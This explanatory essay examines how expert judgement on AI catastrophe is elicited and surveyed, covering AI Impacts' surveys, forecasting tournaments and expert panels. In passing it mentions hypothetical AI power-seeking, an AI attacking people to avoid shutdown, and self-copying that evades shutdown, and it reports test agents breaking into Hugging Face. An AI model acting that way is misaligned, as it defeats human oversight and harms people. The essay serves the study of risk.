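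The group then agrees on one distribution. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion could reasonably believe, draws the curve, and lets the group correct it. The experts don't each have to adopt the final distribution as their own belief.

Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that averaging would leave in place. If the experts who said 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 had different disasters in mind, the panel can agree on a definition and estimate again. But a senior or talkative member may pull the group towards a poor answer. A single agreed curve can also hide how much the experts disagreed at first, so the panel's report should include their first estimates.

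### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps answers anonymous to limit the influence of dominant group members. Experts send in their estimates and reasons, and the organizers return a summary. The experts can then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Because they don't have to meet, the method suits large groups, such as the 272 AI experts in a recent study.

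The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Experts first look into the question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, and make a second private estimate. The organizers average these second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

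Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges makes the ranges comparable. If an expert's best estimate is 20, with a range of 10 to 30 and 50% confidence, the organizers can stretch the range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/50, which gives 4 to 36. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, used this approach with ten experts on threats to wildlife around Lake Bryde in Western Australia. They added test questions, as Cooke does, but the experts' weights ran only from 0.25 to 0.50, so every expert's judgement still counted.

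Two details of that study are a warning for work on rare disasters. On one test question, the experts strongly agreed that a local shrub regrows only from seed, and they were wrong. Before the detailed analysis, they also discarded any combination of a threat and a species group that they gave a 5% chance or less of causing a loss within 20 years, which removed more than 250 of 322 combinations. If each discarded combination had a 1% chance, together they would cause two or three losses on average, and the detailed analysis would include none of them.

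It isn't clear how much it helps experts to revise their answers. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which participants learned about a medical problem from simulated data, so the researchers knew what the participants should have concluded. Participants who revised their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more accurate than those who didn't. But real experts also learn one another's reasons, which a summary of numbers leaves out.

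A study of two bays in New Zealand looked at what a full workshop does. Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, interviewed people who worked on or studied the bays about threats to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and wildlife. The experts scored the damage from each threat between 0 and 1, with a range and a best estimate. They then debated the threats in a Delphi-like workshop and scored them again in private. The researchers compared the answers of the 14 people who did both:

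| Subject | Best estimates moved closer to the average by | Ranges widened by |
|---|---|---|
| Shellfish farming | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Fisheries | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Recreation | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Wildlife | 0.08 | 0.16 |

After the workshop, the experts agreed more but were less certain, and gave wider ranges. Conforming to the group would probably have made them more confident, so the wider ranges are evidence against conformity. They agreed more partly because they clarified their language. Before the workshop, some experts blamed farming and others blamed forestry or dredging. During the discussion, many found that they shared a concern about mud washing into the bays or being stirred up there.

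The evidence is thin, though. Only two people answered the questions on fisheries. There was also no control group, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow. Experts' ranges often are, but nobody could check these because the true damage scores were unknown.

### Guidance for food safety and health care

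The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments but lets assessors choose the method. Before finishing its guidance, it ran a year-long trial in which every panel and unit applied a draft to at least one assessment. Assessors raised concerns about putting numbers on uncertainty, and many of these concerns were about relying on expert judgement. Some suggested that the analysis was irrelevant to their type of work, and there were worries about time. Another difficulty was that laws and officials sometimes demand a plain yes or no.

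EFSA's Scientific Committee kept the requirement to quantify uncertainty. Benford and colleagues explain that words such as "unlikely" are ambiguous and can imply that a risk is acceptable, which is for officials to decide. Officials also have to compare quantities, such as how much of a chemical people eat and how much is harmful, so they need to know how likely the first is to exceed the second. Assessors short of time can use a simpler analysis. Where the law demands a yes or no answer, assessors and officials can agree on criteria for giving one.

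The committee did accept that assessors can't quantify everything, but said they should give a number for the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as possible and describe the rest in words. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that a contaminant is below the safe level, but can't say how likely it is that the samples represent what people eat. They then have to state that the 95% holds only if the samples are representative.

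This approach is demanding for food scientists, who may never have had to state a probability. The companion document, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), recommends basic training in probability judgements for all assessors.

In health care, Bojke and colleagues similarly say that elicitation should suit experts who know the subject but are unlikely to have training in probability and statistics. They recommend choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject and teaching them to express uncertainty as part of the exercise. They also recommend asking at least five experts individually about simple things they could observe, such as how many patients out of 100 recover, and combining the answers with equal weights. They accept that weighting experts by their performance may sometimes be preferable, but find it difficult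 to see where the performance scores would come from in health care.

In the "chips and bins" technique, experts build a probability distribution by placing counters in columns, each representing a range of values. The technique is easy to grasp but can be too coarse for rare events. With 20 counters, each is worth 5%, so an expert can't give a column a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Much of this advice is based on experience and practicality more than on experiments. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found full agreement on only a few points, such as running a pilot, recording the experts' reasons and using five to ten experts. The guidelines disagreed about whether experts should answer alone or as a group.

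### Experts and test questions for AI risk

These choices are harder for AI because it isn't clear who the experts are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the risk from advanced systems. They concentrated on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways people might lose control of AI.

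The participants considered three possible sources of estimates, including specialists in the danger itself and skilled general forecasters. The specialists, such as people who know how attackers break into a power company's network, offer the most valid judgements, but few of them also know what current AI can do. Participants doubted that the forecasters' skill would extend to technical questions such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack.

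The third source was language models playing the role of experts. They are cheap and always available, and some of their estimates have correlated well with those of human experts. But estimates that correlate well can still all be ten times too high. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the models are the same kind of system as those whose risk they are estimating. Officials may also trust the models less than they trust people.

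Cooke's method could help the organizers choose between these groups if they had suitable test questions. The workshop didn't propose any, but two of its ideas for checking risk models come close. One is the uplift trial, which measures how much an AI model adds to what people can do without it. Researchers give some novices access to a model and others no access, then set both groups the same hacking challenge. Before the trial, specialists, forecasters and language models could all estimate how many people in each group will succeed. The organizers would have to wait for the answers, but Cooke's method allows this. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* notes that the answers to test questions may become known only later in a study.

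The other idea is to compare estimates with records of past incidents. This is difficult because reports of the same attack can differ widely on the damage, and databases often don't record whether AI was involved. Language models' training data may also include the answers, so questions for them should be about incidents that happened after training.

An expert who did well on these tests would deserve more weight on how much AI helps a novice hacker. Good results would be weaker evidence that the expert can judge whether a criminal group will attempt a major attack, because researchers running a trial recruit the participants and tell them what to do. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical analogues, so organizers would struggle even to judge which test questions were relevant.

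## What AI researchers say about catastrophic risk

Most evidence about how AI researchers judge catastrophic risk comes from ordinary surveys, in which people answer alone, without training or test questions. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

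### What the 10% means

AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents got one of two other versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

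The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 75%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 18.3%, as in the survey. Without the most worried researcher, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would fall to 12%. If the least worried researcher had answered one in a billion instead of 0.1%, neither average would noticeably change. So neither average shows whether the unworried researchers think the chance is 1 in 1,000 or far lower.

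The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a little over a year later, but this overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. If two in every hundred respondents in 2024 had written 5% instead of 10%, the median across the three versions would have been below 10%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' journal article on the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

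People often repeat the result without mentioning that respondents were also asked to count futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes when they had the chance.

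### Four questions about the same danger

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of the three versions. It also asked everyone how likely various long-run results of high-level machine intelligence were, from extremely good to extremely bad. (High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.) The median answers in 2023 were:

| Event | Median |
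|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad results, such as extinction | 5% |

A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the probability in the second row should be no higher than the one in the first. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Yet the median for the narrower event was twice as high. Support theory predicts this kind of mistake, because "inability to control" brings to mind a specific way disaster could happen and "future AI advances" does not. The true inconsistency may be smaller than a factor of two, because medians jump between round numbers.

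AI Impacts takes the similarity of the four medians as a sign that the finding is robust. The similarity does show that no single wording produced the result. However, adding "within the next 100 years" did not change the median. That is reasonable if nearly all the danger falls within a century, but some respondents may write 5% for any disaster that seems unlikely and serious. Their answers would then be consistent without distinguishing between different risks.

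The list of outcomes could also have raised some answers. It had five categories, so an equal split gives each 20%. A researcher who thought an extremely bad result was impossible, but moved a quarter of the way toward an equal split, would answer 5%. This can't fully explain the 5% medians, because the other three questions had no such list.

More seriously, researchers may write 5% when they mean something thousands of times smaller, as the public seems to have done when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would presumably write 0% or 1%. But the public's median was also 5% before the institute changed the question, so people can answer 5% without firmly believing the probability is anywhere near that.

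AI Impacts has a better argument, based on the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had more opportunity to notice an enormous mistake in their own estimates, yet their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. AI Impacts could test for such mistakes directly by phrasing the question in odds for a random tenth of its next respondents.

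### Who replied

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. With so few replies, the result could be wrong if worried researchers were more willing to respond.

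Suppose researchers who give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others. They made up 51% of respondents, so they would still be about 34% of the people invited, although the median for the whole group would be below 10%. They would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply for their true share to be as low as one in ten.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias. The invitation to its 2023 survey described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few could have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. But only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and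 not all of those work on safety.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about that subject, meaning at most a few conversations. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so committed campaigners didn't produce the 2023 result. The match is less reassuring about the quality of the estimates, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same typical answer as people who had studied it.

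Some known gaps in the sample bias the results in opposite directions. In 2023, women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often but gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

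### When machines can do everything

Nobody can check the catastrophe estimates against outcomes, but two other questions in the survey test whether researchers' forecasts are coherent. One group estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another estimated when every occupation will be fully automatable. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, because a job consists of tasks. The years by which researchers gave each a 50% chance were:

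| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between when researchers expect AI to do everything better than people and when they expect it to be widely used has nearly halved in two years, but it is still longer than most careers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi responded to the 2023 results by asking whether researchers really expect to have such AI and then leave it mostly unused for generations, during part of which AI would also be doing AI research.

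According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute. Some respondents may have answered a different question from the one asked. Perhaps people who hear "every task" picture tasks like their own, whereas people who hear "every occupation" think of the last job that would be automated. Others may have estimated when jobs will disappear, which depends on laws and customs as well as on what machines can do.

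AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year. Using the 2023 answers to both questions, it suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A range is better than 2047 alone, but it doesn't show readers that much of its width comes from how the questions were worded.

Question wording affected the researchers' answers about catastrophe much less than their answers about timing, so it would be unfair to assume that both are equally unstable. But the two subjects are connected, because someone who expects machines to surpass people at everything in 2098 is considering a different problem from someone who expects it in 2042. Researchers would have 56 more years to work on safety.

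### Asking without mentioning extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the existential-risk view is built into the survey's questions. After the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the criticism that asking how likely AI is to cause extinction promotes the idea that extinction is a serious possibility.

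The objection applies to some questions more than others. A question about the long-run results of high-level machine intelligence presupposes that someone will build it, so a researcher who doubts this has no natural way to answer. A question about whether AI will cause extinction presupposes less, since a sceptic can answer zero. But it still singles out one danger among many, and a respondent may conclude that the organizers expect a non-negligible probability.

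AI Impacts replies to such complaints that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. It adds that hardly anyone dropped out, which is a good answer to the suspicion that sceptics left the survey but doesn't show that the questions had no effect on the people who stayed. Comparing the answers of respondents who read about everyday risks first with everyone else's would test part of Dietterich's objection.

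A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, asking "What worries you most about AI?" and letting them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025). The team tried automated methods of sorting the replies but ended up sorting them by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports.

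The team concludes that researchers are mostly not concerned about an existential threat. The 3% figure doesn't establish this, because the question asked only for the biggest worry. A danger that every researcher ranked second would have scored zero. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance some time after 2060 and still be more worried about disinformation, which is already here.

AI Impacts' own figures support the idea that researchers worry more about other things. In 2024 it listed possible developments over the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved:

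| Development | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools; authoritarian control; inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

Misaligned AI wasn't researchers' leading worry in either survey, but the surveys differ in how common the worry appears. When AI Impacts named it, 46% of respondents expressed serious concern, while 3% in the other survey put an existential threat first without prompting. Quoting only one of these figures could make the same profession look either alarmed or unconcerned.

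The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts points this out while defending its own methods, so it isn't neutral, but a 4% response rate leaves even more room for bias than AI Impacts' 10%.

Researchers who are optimistic about AI can still see a substantial chance of catastrophe. In the University College London survey, 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

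### Knowing the arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they give such different estimates of P(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he reports that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

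Knowledge may raise concern. An engineer who has never heard the argument that AI systems would seek power has little reason to expect it, and may change their mind on hearing it. Alternatively, concern may come first. People who already suspect that AI is dangerous may look for books and colleagues that discuss the danger and learn the vocabulary from them, while those who find the idea silly never learn it.

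Similar correlations between familiarity and belief in other subjects don't settle which explanation is more likely. People who can name many homeopathic remedies probably trust homeopathy more than average, because believers are the ones who study it. People who understand how vaccines work may also trust vaccines more than average, but with better reason.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought little about the social impact of very capable machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else. This suggests that thinking about the subject is only weakly linked to concern, though people can think about it without knowing the arguments. At the Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates most after hearing Soares, so exposure to arguments can probably increase concern, at least when the main speaker is on one side. To decide between the two readings, researchers could teach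 the main ideas and the best objections to a random half of a group of AI researchers, then compare both halves' estimates.

Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI systems could improve themselves, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this would cause explosive growth.

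Company researchers may know something that academics don't, because they work with systems before release. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, and they work among people who expect it too. Their employers benefit if investors believe that progress will be rapid. Interviews with 25 people aren't enough to determine how much each of these factors matters, and none of the factors would show which group is right.

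The same kind of selection affects the whole profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These people might expect powerful AI sooner, but their views on catastrophe are harder to guess. Their belief that AI will be very powerful makes disaster easier to imagine, but their choice to build it suggests some confidence that it will turn out well.

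### Different groups and different disasters

Surveys of people who work on AI safety usually produce higher estimates of catastrophic risk than surveys of AI researchers in general. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most people choose this work because they think the risk is large, so the figure doesn't show what an average researcher would conclude after learning as much as these leaders have. Superforecasters, who didn't choose their field out of concern about AI, give much lower estimates.

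Selection can affect an audience's estimates even more. Before Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% in 2023 on the question from which the audience's was adapted. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend. They also mention the two years of progress between the surveys, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and the added condition that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

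Interviews with prominent insiders are even less representative. In a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the producers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented.

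Small polls can also include clusters of respondents whose answers aren't independent. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. If the three had discussed the question with each other, their answers may amount to one opinion rather than three. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little was known to give an estimate.

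Other experts have estimated the chance of much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

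Those two examples differ greatly in severity. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's output. A bad enough cyberattack could cause a loss that large without killing anyone. An expert could give such losses a 15% chance by 2030 and human extinction a 1 in 10,000 chance without contradiction.

The 18 results are also hard to combine into a single risk because the dangers overlap. An attack on a power grid might count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, and whatever makes one of them likely may make the other likely too. If each danger had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. With overlap and shared causes, it could be much closer to 10% than to 85%.

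### From an estimate to a policy

AI Impacts asked researchers which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower rate had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. Half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so some of them must still have preferred the current rate or a faster one.

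These views needn't be irrational. A researcher may think that slowing down would give the lead to a less careful developer, or that AI will cure diseases and each year of delay costs lives. How likely disaster is matters less to the decision than how much the policy would change that probability. The following three researchers, for example, could all be coherent:

| Researcher | Risk at the current rate | Risk after a slowdown | Likely view |
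|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | For a slowdown |
| B | 10% | 12% | Against |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | For, if the cost is modest |

Researcher A agrees with Researcher B about the danger but with Researcher C about the policy. Anyone who surveyed them only about the danger would misjudge which policies they want.

Researchers agree more about policies that seem useful across a wide range of probabilities. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can support that as easily as someone who puts it at 30%, because the research costs little compared with AI development and doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

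More recent figures suggest that support for a slowdown has grown. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. A quarter preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently drawing on the same survey, reported in November that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

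"Stopping" is a strong word for a temporary pause, which fewer than one in six respondents chose. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move the combined figure of about 55% by ten percentage points either way. That isn't enough to explain the difference from AI Impacts' 34%, but the two organizations recruited people differently and asked different questions. Events may also have changed minds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company Hugging Face, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development.

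Higher estimates of catastrophe don't seem to explain the difference. In AI Impacts' survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Just over 40% of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named malicious use by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2% named effects on the economy, institutions and the concentration of power. A researcher could want slower development for any of these reasons while giving extinction a very low probability.

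The Delphi study came closer to measuring what a policy would change, because its experts also rated the risks on the assumption that governments and companies had adopted practical safeguards. Under that assumption, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Counting risks above a threshold is a crude measure of benefit, since a fall from 11% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 40% to 1%. A survey could instead ask each researcher for the probability of catastrophe with and without a specific policy, such as a one-year pause in training the largest models. The answers would show whether opponents of a pause think it wouldn't reduce the risk or think the risk is already very low.

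## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in a survey, people explain their forecasts, read one another's objections and revise, and the organizers reward those who turn out to be right. For forecasts of human extinction, the organizers need some other way to reward people, since no one who correctly predicted it would be alive to receive a prize.

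### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other threats. The 172 questions ranged from human extinction by 2100 to the price of hydrogen in 2024.

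Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that a mixed team. In the last stage, they read another team's written arguments. The organizers gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, including forecasts of smaller events that could lead to it, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

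For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability, but they also predicted the median answers of the other experts and the superforecasters, and were scored on those predictions. If the experts' median for some danger is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.4%, someone who believes the probability is 10% can say so and still get a perfect score by predicting 3% and 0.4%. The hope is that people who can predict what careful forecasters will conclude have weighed the same evidence. But if the forecasters share a mistake, the participants who best predict that mistake get the highest scores.

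High scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. That top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know each other.

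### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians below come from Hadshar and from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, including the discussion under it:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
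| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute reported. But the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction were seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. The experts were more pessimistic in general. Across all participants, those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, which suggests that part of the disagreement had little to do with AI.

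Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely of these dangers to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4%, but that AI was the most likely to kill everyone. For pathogens, they put the probability of a catastrophe on that scale at 1.8%, roughly half of it from engineered pathogens, and the probability of extinction at 0.012%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly 1 in 6 AI catastrophes to leave almost nobody alive, compared with 1 in 50 nuclear wars and 1 in 150 pandemics of that size. They gave less thought to the pathogen questions, which the organizers moved from the main tournament to a later survey because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

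The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the dangers. According to Hadshar, they favored AI for the extra resources because they thought AI safety was underfunded at the time, even though they considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

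### Why so few minds changed

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Sceptical participants said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might attack to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

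Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten the details. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the mixed teams lost many of the people who might have argued that the risks were worrying.

The experts who took part were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. Many of these experts had probably already heard the main objections and rejected them.

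Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

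The first of these findings has other possible explanations. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far surpasses people would honestly give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to excuse, although people who spend their time with worried colleagues could make that mistake without wanting to confirm their beliefs.

Closing a gap of this size also takes strong evidence. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Seeing an AI system do something dangerous might be strong enough evidence, but a clever argument on a forum rarely is, because somebody would probably have written it either way.

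### Looking for events that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would settle their dispute. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

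Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

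The groups seemed to understand each other's arguments. In a closing survey, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This is evidence against the theory that superforecasters in the first tournament hadn't understood the case for concern, though people can summarize an argument well without fully understanding it.

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A good crux also has an uncertain answer. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives median answers for some of them. "Then" is the estimated probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens.

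| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Then | Sceptics: chance | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Most of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
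| The typical superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

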